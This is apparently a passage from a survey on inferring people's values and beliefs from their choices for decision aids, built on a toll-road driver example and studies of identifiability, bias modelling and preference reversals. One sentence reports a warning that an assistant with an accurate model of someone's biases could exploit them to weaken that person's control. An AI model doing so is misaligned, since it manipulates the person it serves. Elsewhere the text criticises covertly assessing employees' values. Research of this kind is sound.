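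That assumption matters when someone turns down good advice. Suppose the driver values a minute at 60 pence but wrongly believes that the toll road saves 10 minutes, not 20. The toll road then seems to leave them 4 pounds worse off, so they will almost certainly reject a recommendation to take it, though they would have gained 2 pounds. An aid that assumes the driver knows the true saving treats the refusal as evidence of a low value of time. With an error scale of 1 pound, it lowers the probability that the driver values a minute at 60 pence from 0.84 to 0.39 and starts recommending the free road.

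If the aid had instead started with a 0.50 probability that the driver held this mistaken belief, that probability would have risen to 0.79, and the probability of 60 pence would have fallen only to 0.74. The aid could then have told the driver how much time the toll road saves, which would have helped more than changing the recommendation.

De Peuter and Kaski's advisor keeps a joint posterior over the person's values and biases. It models the person as first picking the best action they can think of, with logit errors, and then deciding whether to switch to the advised action, with a probability that depends on how much better that action seems to them. To choose its advice, the advisor repeatedly draws a possible set of values and biases from the posterior and simulates how that person would react over the rest of the task. It then gives the advice with the best average result in these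 simulations.

The advisor was tested on simulated people in two tasks. In the first, each person planned a day trip by choosing from 100 sights, according to their interests and tolerance for admission prices. About half had an anchoring bias and refused to consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. Over 75 runs, people with the advisor had significantly better trips than those with any alternative method once they had taken at least 18 actions. A version that could also make changes to the plan was ahead from 8 actions onwards. Versions that assumed everyone had the bias, or that nobody did, performed significantly worse after 11 actions than the one that inferred whether each person had it.

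In the second task, the person ran a business with three products for 50 rounds and tended to overestimate or underestimate demand. The table gives the average total reward over 20 runs, with later rewards counting for less.

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 123.7 |
| Program hands control back to the person when unsure | 163.1 |
| Program watches 10 actions, then takes over | 165.6 |
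| Advice plus some automation | 175.0 |
| Advice only | 185.5 |
| Full automation with the person's true values | 187.6 |

Advice alone performed almost as well as a program that knew the person's values from the start, but it required the person to act in every round. When the person could make only a few decisions, it was better for the program to take over immediately, using only its prior.

The advisor estimated people's values only slightly better than the automated methods did. De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of the advisor's lead to people being able to ignore bad advice, while a program's bad action takes effect. But the simulated people rejected bad advice because they followed the same kind of decision model that the advisor used to predict them. The experiments did not test what happens if that model is wrong, or if real people accept bad advice. De Peuter and Kaski also warn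 that an assistant with an accurate model of someone's biases could exploit those biases to weaken that person's control.

### Narrowing the choice without learning utilities

An aid can improve decisions without estimating anyone's utilities if everyone agrees on the goal. The system in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), for example, removes the less promising actions and makes the person choose from the rest.

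A separately trained AI agent scores every available action, and the system rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. The system then lets the person choose the best action or any other whose score, after a small random boost, is within a margin ε of the best. At ε = 1 the person can choose any available action, while at ε = 0 usually only one remains. The designers choose the margin by trying different values and measuring how well people do.

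In a test of the system, 1,600 people each played ten rounds of a game about containing a wildfire on a grid of 100 squares. Each turn, the player chose one burning square to put out. The measure of success was how few squares caught fire. With the best margin, close to 0.1, players did about 30% better than players without the system and 2.3% better than the AI agent alone. The smaller gain is more striking because the agent was already much better than unaided players, and letting people choose among its top options still improved the result.

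These results come from real people, unlike De Peuter and Kaski's, but from one simple game in which the designers had fixed what counted as success. The method would not transfer directly to two drivers who value time differently. A system that scored roads by speed could remove the free road, which is the right choice for one of them, and neither driver could overrule it. A short list has the same problem if the person can choose only from that list. The aid then needs good estimates of the person's utilities before it removes anything.

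### Whose values the advice should serve

The driver in the examples both pays the tolls and saves the time, but in an organisation one person may choose while someone else bears the cost. Suppose a delivery driver's choices imply a value of 60 pence a minute, but the company pays the tolls and values the driver's time at 30 pence a minute. Paying the 10-pound toll to save 20 minutes is then a net gain of 2 pounds by the driver's values and a net loss of 4 pounds by the company's. More data on the driver's choices can't settle which value the aid should use.

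ADDAM based its recommendations on the operator's own utilities. Davis and colleagues observed that its estimates would distinguish a miserly operator from one with a "cost be damned" strategy. Its advice would therefore help the second operator apply that strategy more consistently, using the navy's money. They also suggested using the utilities to compare an operator's values with the organisation's standards, but the comparison doesn't determine which should take priority.

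Averaging the two values is a poor solution. With equal weights, a minute is worth 45 pence and the aid recommends the free road. But using equal weights is a decision about how much the driver's wishes count, and nobody has openly made it. It is clearer for the company to set limits and for the aid to use the driver's values within them. For example, the company could refuse to pay more than 45 pence per minute saved, and the aid could use the driver's estimate for any toll within that limit. This fits the kind of organisation that Davis and colleagues thought would benefit most, one that sets general guidelines but leaves people some freedom in following them.

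Limits are most justified where the organisation or the public bears the consequences, and the operator's values should count for more where the consequences, such as fatigue, fall mainly on the operator. A gap between the two sets of utilities may reflect what the operator knows rather than a difference in what the operator wants. The delivery driver may know that late parcels lose customers, which would make the company's own figure too low. The company should ask about the gap before it corrects the driver.

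That conversation can happen only if the driver knows about the estimates. Davis and colleagues listed as an advantage of their method that the decision maker "need not be aware that his utilities are being assessed". They meant that the program doesn't interrupt the work. In their main trial, they told the men who received advice that the advice depended on their own past behaviour. But the same feature would let an employer measure what its staff care about without telling them, and hold the results against them.

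Hiding the adaptation from people may not make the advice work better. In the pilot study, operators who knew that the aid adapted to them made choices more consistent with its model, while the advice seemed to exaggerate the differences between operators who didn't know. Each group had only three students, so this is weak evidence. A stronger, practical reason for telling people is that they can correct the aid. A driver who knows that it has valued their time at 60 pence a minute can say that they were paying to avoid the lorries.

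## Why observed choices may not show what a person values

An aid may mistake a driver's dislike of lorries for a high value of time. Unless the driver corrects it, the aid may never detect the mistake, because both explanations predict the same choices on the same roads. This is a failure of identification. Data identify a value function if unlimited observations of the same kind would rule out all the others. Rawat and Rust describe identification as a problem shared by econometrics and machine learning, since in both fields several value functions can account for the same behaviour.

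### Ambiguity that does no harm

Utilities have no natural zero point or unit. If the aid counts in pence instead of pounds, the driver's utilities become 100 times larger. If it adds 50 to the utility of both roads, the difference between them stays the same. Neither change affects which road has the higher expected utility, so the advice stays the same. In general, U and aU + b are equivalent for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

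Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this kind of ambiguity unproblematic and distinguish it from ambiguity that more varied observations can remove. For example, the driver who always pays 6 pounds to save 15 minutes might value a minute at 45 pence or at 2 pounds. If the toll rises to 12 pounds, these values lead to different advice but also to different choices, so the aid can learn from what the driver does then.

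More varied tolls don't help if the aid is wrong about what the driver believes.

### Beliefs that look like values

A driver pays 6 pounds for a toll road that saves 15 minutes, but believes that it saves only 10. The payment therefore shows that the driver values a minute at more than 60 pence. An aid that assumes the driver's beliefs are correct infers only that the value is above 40 pence, and might estimate it at 45. Another road then opens with a 10-pound toll and a posted time saving of 20 minutes. Using its estimate of 45 pence, the aid recommends the free road, which leaves the driver at least 2 pounds worse off than the toll road would.

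If a driver overestimates the time a toll road saves, the aid can recommend repeating the mistake. A driver who values a minute at 35 pence and thinks the road saves 20 minutes expects to gain 1 pound by paying a 6-pound toll. If the road saves only 15 minutes, the driver loses 75 pence. The aid treats the payment as evidence that v, the driver's value of a minute in pounds, is above 0.40, and recommends paying again.

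Recording more trips on the same toll road does not show how much a driver values time without also measuring how much time the driver expects to save. A driver who values a minute at 60 pence and expects to save 10 minutes will pay any toll up to 6 pounds. So will a driver who values a minute at 40 pence and correctly expects to save 15. Their choices reveal only the product of the value per minute and the number of minutes they expect to save.

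Probabilities cause the same difficulty. Suppose the two roads normally take equally long, but the free road sometimes has a jam that adds 30 minutes. If the driver pays tolls of up to 6 pounds, the probability they assign to a jam multiplied by v must be 0.20. They might expect a jam on half of all mornings and value a minute at 40 pence, or expect one on a quarter of mornings and value a minute at 80 pence. One morning the radio reports a jam, and the toll is 15 pounds. Avoiding the jam is worth 12 pounds at 40 pence a minute and 24 pounds at 80 pence, so the aid should recommend the toll road only if the driver values a minute at 80 pence.

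Leonard Savage showed that choices can separate beliefs from values under certain conditions. According to *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, his second, third and fourth axioms make this possible. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon describe one such condition, state independence, in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). State independence means that an outcome has the same value whatever the state of the world. It fails for a driver who finds a minute in a jam worse than a minute on an open road.

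*Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) formally sets out a two-step method that an analyst can use if the conditions hold. The analyst first works out the utilities, apart from their zero point and unit, from choices between options with certain outcomes, and then infers the beliefs from choices between uncertain options. For example, if the driver's choices on a road with a guaranteed saving put v at 0.40, the driver must think that jams have a probability of one half. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) extends the idea to people who decide how closely to study their options before choosing. An analyst can in principle recover even their incorrect beliefs, but only after identifying all the utilities, and some of those are hard to identify without knowing what people believed at the start.

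Even when choices can identify a person's utilities in principle, a realistic number of choices may reveal little about them. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) simulated choices between uncertain options and tried to recover the beliefs and utilities behind them, but the choices barely separated the two. Adding gambles with known probabilities should identify the utilities, but for the same total number of choices it reduced the uncertainty about them by less than 1%. More informative gambles might reduce it further, but Helzner leaves their design to future work.

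### Unnoticed options, habits and orders

A choice is evidence of a person's values only relative to the options they considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all they notice. The shop also sells a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A program that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Similarly, a driver may pay 9 pounds on one toll road without knowing that another saves the same time for 6. If the aid also learns a weight for scenery, it may infer that the view from the more expensive road is worth at least 3 pounds to the driver.

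Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes on small grids, where a program had to infer how much a simulated person disliked crossing lava. The mistake was usually too small to change the route the program chose, but in a few cases it led to a much worse route. The worst cases occurred when the person had overlooked the best option and the program had also left out some options the person did consider. In the extreme case, the person's choice looked like the worst one on the program's list, so the program inferred nearly the opposite of the person's values.

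Habits can mislead an aid in a similar way. Suppose a driver started paying the toll when it was 3 pounds and still pays without thinking now that it is 6. The aid infers that v is above 0.40, but the driver's only deliberate choice showed that v was above 0.20.

Habit can sometimes be told apart from value because it makes each choice depend on the one before. If the toll rises slowly from 3 pounds to 9 and then falls back, a driver who acts only on v stops and restarts paying at the same toll, apart from occasional errors. A driver with a habit stops at a higher toll and restarts at a lower one. A model that includes a tendency to repeat the last action, like the one by Abels and colleagues, can use this pattern, but only if the toll changes enough to produce it.

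When people follow orders, their choices may not show their own values at all. If a company tells its delivery driver to pay any toll below 40 pence per minute saved, the driver's record will look exactly like that of someone who values a minute at 40 pence. Benavoli and colleagues describe a customer-service clerk who decides whether to refund a purchase. They define each outcome by the company's cash flow and whether the decision meets its returns policy. A program could then learn how much weight the clerk gives the policy, provided the clerk sometimes breaks it. If the clerk never does, the record doesn't show what the clerk would do without the policy.

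### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

Each of these problems involves a particular gap between what people value and what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer can't determine the size of that gap from behaviour alone, even if they know what the person would do in every possible situation.

An explanation of behaviour can be divided into a value function and a planner, the procedure that turns values into actions. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An explanation is compatible with the behaviour if its planner, applied to its value function, produces the person's decision policy. The table lists some compatible explanations of a driver who pays whenever the toll is below 45 pence per minute saved.

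| What the driver values | How the driver decides |
|---|---|
| A minute at 45 pence | Picks the better road |
| A minute at 90 pence | Halves every time saving, then picks the road that seems better |
| Wasting time and money, at the same rate of exchange | Always picks the worse road |
| Nothing | Follows the rule regardless |
| Following the rule | Picks whatever the rule requires |

Any value function can be made consistent with a person's observed choices, because it can be paired with a planner (a rule that turns values into choices) that ignores the values and produces those same choices.

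An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the values and the planner. They then argue as follows:

1. Every compatible explanation contains enough information to generate the policy, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the policy itself.
2. The last two explanations in the table consist of the policy and a few extra instructions, so they are about as short as any explanation can be.
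3. Reversing both the values and the planner, as in the third row, adds almost nothing to the length. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish someone's values from their exact opposite.
4. A realistic explanation has to record which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. The policy doesn't contain this information, so the realistic explanation is probably longer than the empty ones.

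They prove the first three steps for programming languages in which a few basic operations are short. The fourth is a conjecture, which they support with evidence about human biases. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people would have to give the size of this effect and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

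The fourth step is weak for the driver in the table because the sensible explanation in the first row is also short. The fourth step applies better to people with many systematic biases. The third step applies both to the driver and to those people.

Despite this result, someone can still know what a driver wants, but only by relying partly on assumptions that don't come from observing the driver. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They point out that people must share many of them, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

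An aid can rule out drivers who want to waste money without controversy. Choosing between the first two rows is harder because both describe ordinary people. If a toll road costs 9 pounds and saves 15 minutes, the driver who values a minute at 45 pence should avoid it, while the one who values a minute at 90 pence would gain 4.50 pounds by taking it.

### Assumptions and evidence that narrow the possibilities

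One reply is to build known human weaknesses into the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) estimates a person's values, beliefs and biases together. The main bias it models is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is a constant. With k at 1 and the delay in days, someone would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, they would switch to the $100.

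In the simulations, a diner walks across a grid to a restaurant. A naive diner sets out for a vegetarian cafe but gives in to temptation on passing a doughnut shop. A sophisticated diner expects this and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The program starts with a prior over the possible utilities, beliefs, types of discounting and error scales, and updates it after each walk.

In one test, a diner ate doughnuts twice and went to the cafe once, by the longer route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the cafe. A version that did not model the bias inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the detour as an error. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, 54% thought the diner preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points.

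This is weak support, since 54% is close to an even split. Agreement with human judges also shows only that the program's assumptions match theirs. Evans and colleagues themselves want a better standard for evaluating such programs. Their method doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because it assumes a short list of biases. But with those assumptions, the program can infer that someone prefers the option they chose less often.

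Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can also help show what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and matches Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he has the stronger hand. Knowing whether Alice looked at the cards or at Bob would distinguish these explanations, and so would watching her play when she knows Bob's hand.

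A third kind of evidence is how likely people say they would be to choose each option in hypothetical situations. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) presents a method for combining these answers with people's real choices. The answers must capture the hidden characteristics that affect the real choices, such as a dislike of lorries, but they don't have to be accurate forecasts. The method gives a single estimate when the same people supply both kinds of data, and a range when the answers and choices come from different data sets.

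### What different kinds of data leave open

Some ambiguity remains even if the aid has a correct model of how the person decides. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much for several kinds of data, assuming an unlimited amount of each. They studied tasks with several steps, where a reward can depend on the situation, the action and its result. Apart from rewards for steps that can never happen, the data leave the following open:

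| Data | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| The best actions in every situation | Everything that doesn't affect which actions are best |
| Choices with logit errors | How rewards divide between successive steps, and between the possible results of an action |
| Comparisons of parts of a trip, with logit errors | Nothing |
| Comparisons of parts of a trip, without errors | The unit, and in some tasks much more |
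| Choices between gambles on whole trips | The unit, and how rewards divide between steps |

Comparisons with errors reveal more than comparisons without them, because the frequency of a person's mistakes shows how much better one option is, not just which is better. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) similarly finds that when people choose without errors, a range of beliefs fits the same choices. But errors add this information only if they follow the assumed rule exactly.

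Whether the ambiguity matters depends on how the aid will use the value function. The first row of the table gives the rewards from the earlier example of a 9-pound toll road with occasional jams, for a driver who values a minute at 60 pence. The other two rows give different rewards with the same average when the chance of a jam is 20%.

| Reward on a clear day | Reward in a jam | Average with a 20% chance of a jam | Average with a 50% chance |
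|---|---|---|---|
| £3 | −£9 | £0.60 | −£3.00 |
| £0.75 | £0 | £0.60 | £0.38 |
| −£6 | £27 | £0.60 | £10.50 |

As long as the probability of a jam stays at 20%, all three predict the same choices and give the same advice. If it rises to 50%, only the first gives the right advice. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the probabilities of an action's results change, the old data may place no limit on what the learned rewards imply about that action.

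The toll-road aid avoids this problem by assuming that v determines the rewards both on clear days and in jams. A neural network that learns a separate reward for every result doesn't make this assumption, so it would need the averages at both 20% and 50%, which together leave only the first pair of rewards. Skalse and colleagues also show that combining two kinds of data always reduces the ambiguity if each rules out something that the other doesn't.

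### When the error model is slightly wrong

No model of human error is exactly right, so it matters whether small flaws in the model cause small or large errors in the inferred values. Results on this differ, mainly because they allow for different sets of possible value functions.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that in tasks with continuous actions, a tiny flaw in the model of how a person chooses can cause a very large error in the inferred utilities. Their proof uses a hypothetical person constructed to differ from the model at exactly the actions in the data. But they also prove that if the choice probabilities change smoothly enough as the utilities change, the expected squared error in the utilities is at most a constant times the average gap between the assumed and the real choice probabilities.

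They then tested how large the errors are in practice. In some simulations, simulated people crossing a grid underestimated a 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction, or cared too little about later rewards. In a game about landing a spacecraft, simulated pilots misjudged the engine's power or were still learning. In each case, smaller flaws in the model led to smaller errors in the inferred values. The researchers also recorded ten people playing the game, who often crashed because they didn't allow for gravity. When the model was based on near-perfect pilots, the program's estimate of where the players were trying to land was wrong. The estimate improved as the researchers made the model more like the real players.

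Each of these experiments had only one unknown number to infer, such as the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, allow for every possible reward function and reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. If the program assumes a slightly wrong discount factor, or slightly wrong probabilities for the results of actions, the values it infers may be far from the true ones.

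A small change in the discount factor can greatly change the value of an outcome. Suppose that reaching a junction is worth 980 pounds to a driver, and leaving it one step later costs 1,000 pounds. With a discount factor of 0.98, the later cost counts as 980 pounds, so the two amounts cancel and don't affect the driver's choices. With a factor of 0.99, the cost counts as 990 pounds, so reaching the junction has a net value of −10 pounds. Scaling up both amounts would make this difference as large as we like.

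Nobody values a junction that way. The same mistake has little effect when v is the only unknown. For the earlier driver who could pay 1 pound to cross a bridge and then 4 pounds for a motorway, changing the discount factor from 0.98 to 0.99 moves the lowest v at which crossing is worthwhile by less than a tenth of a penny. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible value functions could avoid some of their negative results, provided the true one is still among them. A simple aid with a few well-chosen attributes is therefore less vulnerable to this problem than a flexible one, but more likely to omit something like the lorries.

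Skalse and Abate also report that assuming the wrong error scale does no harm under the logit rule. The inferred utilities can grow or shrink to compensate, unless the designer has fixed the utility of a pound at 1. For example, a driver who pays 6 pounds to save 15 minutes on 73% of trips values a minute at 47 pence if the error scale is 1 pound. If the aid wrongly assumes a scale of 5 pounds, it infers 73 pence. The aid can avoid this mistake by observing choices at several different tolls and estimating the scale.

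Assuming the wrong kind of error can do far more damage than the error itself. *Human irrationality* (2021) found this in simulations that treated every kind of irrational person as someone who follows the logit rule. One simulated person could see only nearby rewards. Similarly, a driver who looks only one junction ahead will refuse to pay for the bridge, however much they value time. An aid that assumes the driver planned the whole route would lower the probability that a minute is worth 60 pence to them from 50% to 3%.

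The program gives no warning when this happens. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that a wrong model of behaviour still produces a well-defined set of rewards, but they may not be the person's own. Allowing for irrationality doesn't always solve the problem either. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for learning from uncertain or imperfect people assumed that their way of choosing stayed fixed, which isn't true of a driver who is still learning the roads.

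### Checks that can expose the problem

Accurate predictions in familiar situations don't show which explanation of a person's choices is right, because rival explanations make the same predictions there. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes they could quit. A model could predict every cigarette this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value. In an experiment described in *Prefrontal mechanisms combining rewards and beliefs in human decision-making*, people performed as if they were maximising expected utility, but the way their choices varied with probabilities and rewards showed that they weren't. Helzner's estimates also passed a standard calibration test even though the data barely separated beliefs from utilities.

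A better check is to find a new situation where the explanations predict different choices. Suppose a driver regularly pays 6 pounds to use a road that saves 15 minutes and has few lorries. The table compares three explanations for this choice, using two new roads. Each new road has a sign showing the correct time saving and as many lorries as the free road.

| Explanation | Usual road | New road: £10 to save 20 minutes | New road: £4 to save 15 minutes |
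|---|---|---|---|
| Values a minute at 45 pence and knows the saving | Pays | Refuses | Pays |
| Values a minute at 65 pence but thinks the usual road saves 10 minutes | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Values a minute at 20 pence and avoiding lorries at £4 | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |

If the driver made no errors, one trip on each of the new roads would distinguish between these explanations, while a thousand more trips on the usual road would not. If the driver did make errors, the aid would need to repeat each test a few times.

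The test can only distinguish between explanations that predict different choices in at least one situation. A driver who values a minute at 90 pence but mentally halves every time saving, even one shown on a sign, would always make the same choices as the driver in the first row, so the aid would need another kind of evidence to tell them apart. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also treats behaviour as only partial evidence of how someone thinks the world works, and examines which actions remain possible when conditions change. If the remaining explanations would lead to different advice, the aid should ask the driver a question before recommending anything.

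Predictions about new situations are hard to test when those situations are hard to arrange. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues used Danish car buyers' choices under a very high tax on new cars to infer what the buyers wanted, and then predicted the effects of cutting the tax. The tax had varied little in the past, so the researchers had few chances to test those predictions against earlier choices.

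Beliefs are often easier to measure than values. Before the trip, the aid can ask how many minutes the driver expects to save. If the driver says 10, the aid uses 10 instead of 15 and correctly concludes that v is above 0.60. It can also tell the driver the true figure and see whether their choices change. Reported beliefs contain errors too, and *Who is More Bayesian* allows for calculation mistakes in the probabilities people report. But the aid can compare an answer about minutes with the actual saving, which makes it easier to check than an answer about values.

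The aid can also estimate utilities separately from choices, for example by asking the driver for the highest toll they would pay. Davis and colleagues similarly compared ADDAM's estimates with the points at which operators said they were indifferent. If the stated and inferred values agree, a habit or false belief is less likely to explain the choices, though the same false belief could affect both. If they disagree, either could be wrong.

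Abels and colleagues made this kind of comparison with language models, estimating the models' preferences from 15 standard tests and from three games in which players' interests partly conflicted. The preferences from the tests did not consistently predict how the models played, but estimates from one game helped somewhat to predict play in the others. These results may not apply to people, but they are a reason to check an aid's estimates against different real decisions as well as against people's answers.

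## When a person's choices do not fit one stable value function

Suppose the driver values a minute at 60 pence on the five workdays, when being late matters, and at 20 pence on the two weekend days. The average over the week is (5 × 0.60 + 2 × 0.20) / 7, or about 49 pence. The usual toll road charges 6 pounds to save 15 minutes, so paying is worthwhile if a minute is worth more than 40 pence. An aid that uses the average recommends paying every day. By following this advice, the driver gains 3 pounds each workday and loses 3 pounds each weekend day, a net gain of 9 pounds over the week. Paying only on workdays would have gained 15 pounds.

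A longer record of the same kind doesn't help. It makes the estimate more precise, but the driver doesn't value a minute at 49 pence on any day. Allowing for errors doesn't help either. A logit model with a single v gives an estimate between the two values, like the pooled estimate for drivers who value time differently. That estimate is about 45 pence if the error scale is 1 pound, and the model treats most of the weekend refusals as mistakes.

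### Four reasons for conflicting choices

A driver who pays a toll one day and refuses it the next may have made a random error, may have values that vary with context or drift over time, or may have no settled value and form one only when a choice comes up. Each of these causes leaves a different pattern in the driver's choices.

| Cause | Pattern in the data | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Different answers to the same question, in no particular order | Repeat identical choices |
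| Context | Similar answers within a context, different answers between contexts | Compare contexts, or vary the wording or the options at random |
| Drift | Earlier choices differ from later ones | Look for a date when the choices changed |
| Values formed while choosing | Answers depend on how someone asks the question, even in the same context | Ask for the same value in two ways, in random order |

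Repeated choices give a direct measure of random error. If someone picks the less valuable option with probability e each time, two answers to the same question differ with probability 2e(1 − e). Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, analysed repeated choices between lotteries. People changed their answers 16% of the time for the easiest comparisons and almost 30% for the hardest, which implies error rates of about 9% and 18%.

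Shubatt and Yang also ran an experiment in which people looked for the cheaper of two phone plans. About 5% of answers changed when one plan was better in nearly every respect, and more than four times as many changed when each plan had large advantages and disadvantages. The pattern remained when they compared pairs with the same difference in cost. The basic logit rule doesn't account for this because it makes errors depend only on the difference in value. An aid that uses it will infer too much about a person's utilities from choices that were hard to make.

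To test for an effect of context, the aid can check whether the conflicting choices occur in the same circumstances. Suppose the driver pays on five days of a week and refuses on the other two. If the refusals were equally likely to fall on any day, the chance of both falling on the weekend would be 1 in 21. If the pattern repeats the next week, the chance of all four refusals falling on weekends is 1 in 1,001. However, if the aid also checks 20 other features, such as the weather and the time of day, about one of them is likely to pass a 5% test by chance.

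The same reasoning works for drift, except that the order of the choices matters. If a driver pays the same toll on eight trips and then refuses it on four, the chance that a random shuffle would produce that exact order is 1 in 495. For messier records, a change-point test compares a model with one value throughout against models where the value changes at some date. It accepts a change only if the fit improves by more than luck could produce after trying every date. The test can find when the choices changed but not why. The driver may have a new job, may have learned that the toll road is slower than it looks, or may be reacting to the aid's own advice.

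Values formed while choosing are harder to distinguish from values that depend on the context. One way to tell them apart is to keep the context fixed and change only the question. On a Saturday, a driver with a settled value for Saturdays should show roughly the same value whether the aid offers a toll of 6 pounds or asks for the highest toll the driver would pay.

Economists also use scores that measure how far a set of choices is from fitting a single value function. Suppose a shopper buys basket A for 10 pounds when basket B would have cost 9 pounds, and later buys B for 10 pounds when A would have cost 9.50. These choices violate the General Axiom of Revealed Preference. Afriat's efficiency index is based on how much the shopper's budgets must be cut to remove the contradiction. Here a cut of just over 5% is enough, because A would then have been too expensive when the shopper bought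 B, so the index is 0.95. A simpler score is the largest share of choices that one value function can explain. For the driver who pays 6 pounds on workdays and refuses at weekends, it is five out of seven, or 71%.

These scores don't depend on the order or context of the choices. A driver who refused on two random days would also score 71%, but the driver with two values scores 100% if the aid scores workdays and weekends separately. A high score also means little if the toll never comes close to the driver's limit.

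### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

The best-known evidence that how much a person values an option can depend on how they are asked comes from research on gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 male students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets. Each pair had a safer bet and a long shot with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

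Students chose the safer bet over the long shot about half the time. But 127 of the 173 students set a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but setting a higher price on the safer bet, was rare, and 144 students never made it. Indifference doesn't seem to explain the reversals, since students who reversed had said they preferred their chosen bet just as strongly as those who were consistent.

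Lichtenstein and Slovic then tested whether random error could alone explain the reversals. They assumed that a student truly prefers the safer bet with probability p, and that choices and prices each fail to match this preference at some fixed rate. From the observed proportions, they calculated that p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295, which is impossible because its maximum is 0.25, at p = 0.5. At that value of p, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common whatever the error rates. But students chose the safer bet and priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1%.

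In a second experiment, students named the most they would pay for each bet instead of a selling price. These students did not price long shots far above the average payoff, and they made fewer reversals, but 46 of 66 still made the expected kind of reversal more often than the opposite kind. The third experiment used real money and a roulette wheel. Fourteen men made each choice and named each price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers before the last round. Six still reversed every time they had chosen the safer bet, and five did so sometimes.

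According to Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, the economists Grether and Plott tried stronger incentives and stricter controls in 1979, expecting them to eliminate preference reversals or greatly reduce them, but the reversals persisted. Lichtenstein and Slovic found them again among casino patrons in Las Vegas, as they reported in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

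Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people naming a price for a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. Their second experiment supports this explanation. As the long shot's prize grew relative to the safer bet's, more students priced the long shot higher, but the size of the prizes did not affect how many chose it. The amounts they could lose affected choices but not prices. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, in *The causes of preference reversal*, also concluded that the main cause is that people overprice bets with a small chance of a large prize.

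Shubatt and Yang tested whether the money scale causes the reversal, using 151 people and bets such as a 98% chance of $4.50 and a 19% chance of $23.50. People mostly chose the safer bets but gave the riskier ones higher money values, as in 1971. Other participants stated what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each bet. They gave the safer bets higher values, in agreement with the choices. The reversal also disappeared for delayed payments when people valued them in days of waiting rather than in money today.

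An aid that asks the driver for the highest acceptable toll may therefore get a different value of time from one that infers it from the driver's choices, even if the driver has no false beliefs or habits. The aid could also ask how many minutes a 6-pound toll road would have to save to be worth taking. If the two answers imply different values of time, the form of the question is affecting the estimate.

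### The case for stable preferences

The reversals do not show whether people lack stable values or have stable values that one of the methods measures badly. To find out, Loomes and Pogrebna compared prices with repeated choices. They offered 184 people a safer bet with an 80% chance of £12 and a long shot with a 25% chance of £50. Each person chose four times between each bet and each of eight sure amounts, from £4 to £11, and eight times between the two bets. The researchers used the choices involving sure amounts to infer the amount each person found as good as each bet. Each person also valued the bets directly by moving a slider.

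| | Inferred from choices | Stated directly |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the safer bet | £8.18 | £8.87 |
| Average value of the long shot | £6.55 | £18.32 |
| People who usually chose the safer bet but valued the long shot more | 12 | 117 |
| People with the opposite reversal | 1 | 1 |

In Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, almost two-thirds of the group showed reversals when their stated values were used, but reversals nearly disappeared when values were inferred from choices. Eighty-five people stated a value for the long shot above £12, the most that the safer bet could pay, yet chose the safer bet all eight times. The choices mostly agreed with one another, which is encouraging for an aid that learns only from choices. But the experiment used a small set of similar options, and agreement among choices doesn't prove that the stated values were wrong. Loomes and Pogrebna say they are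 agnostic about which answers show people's true preferences.

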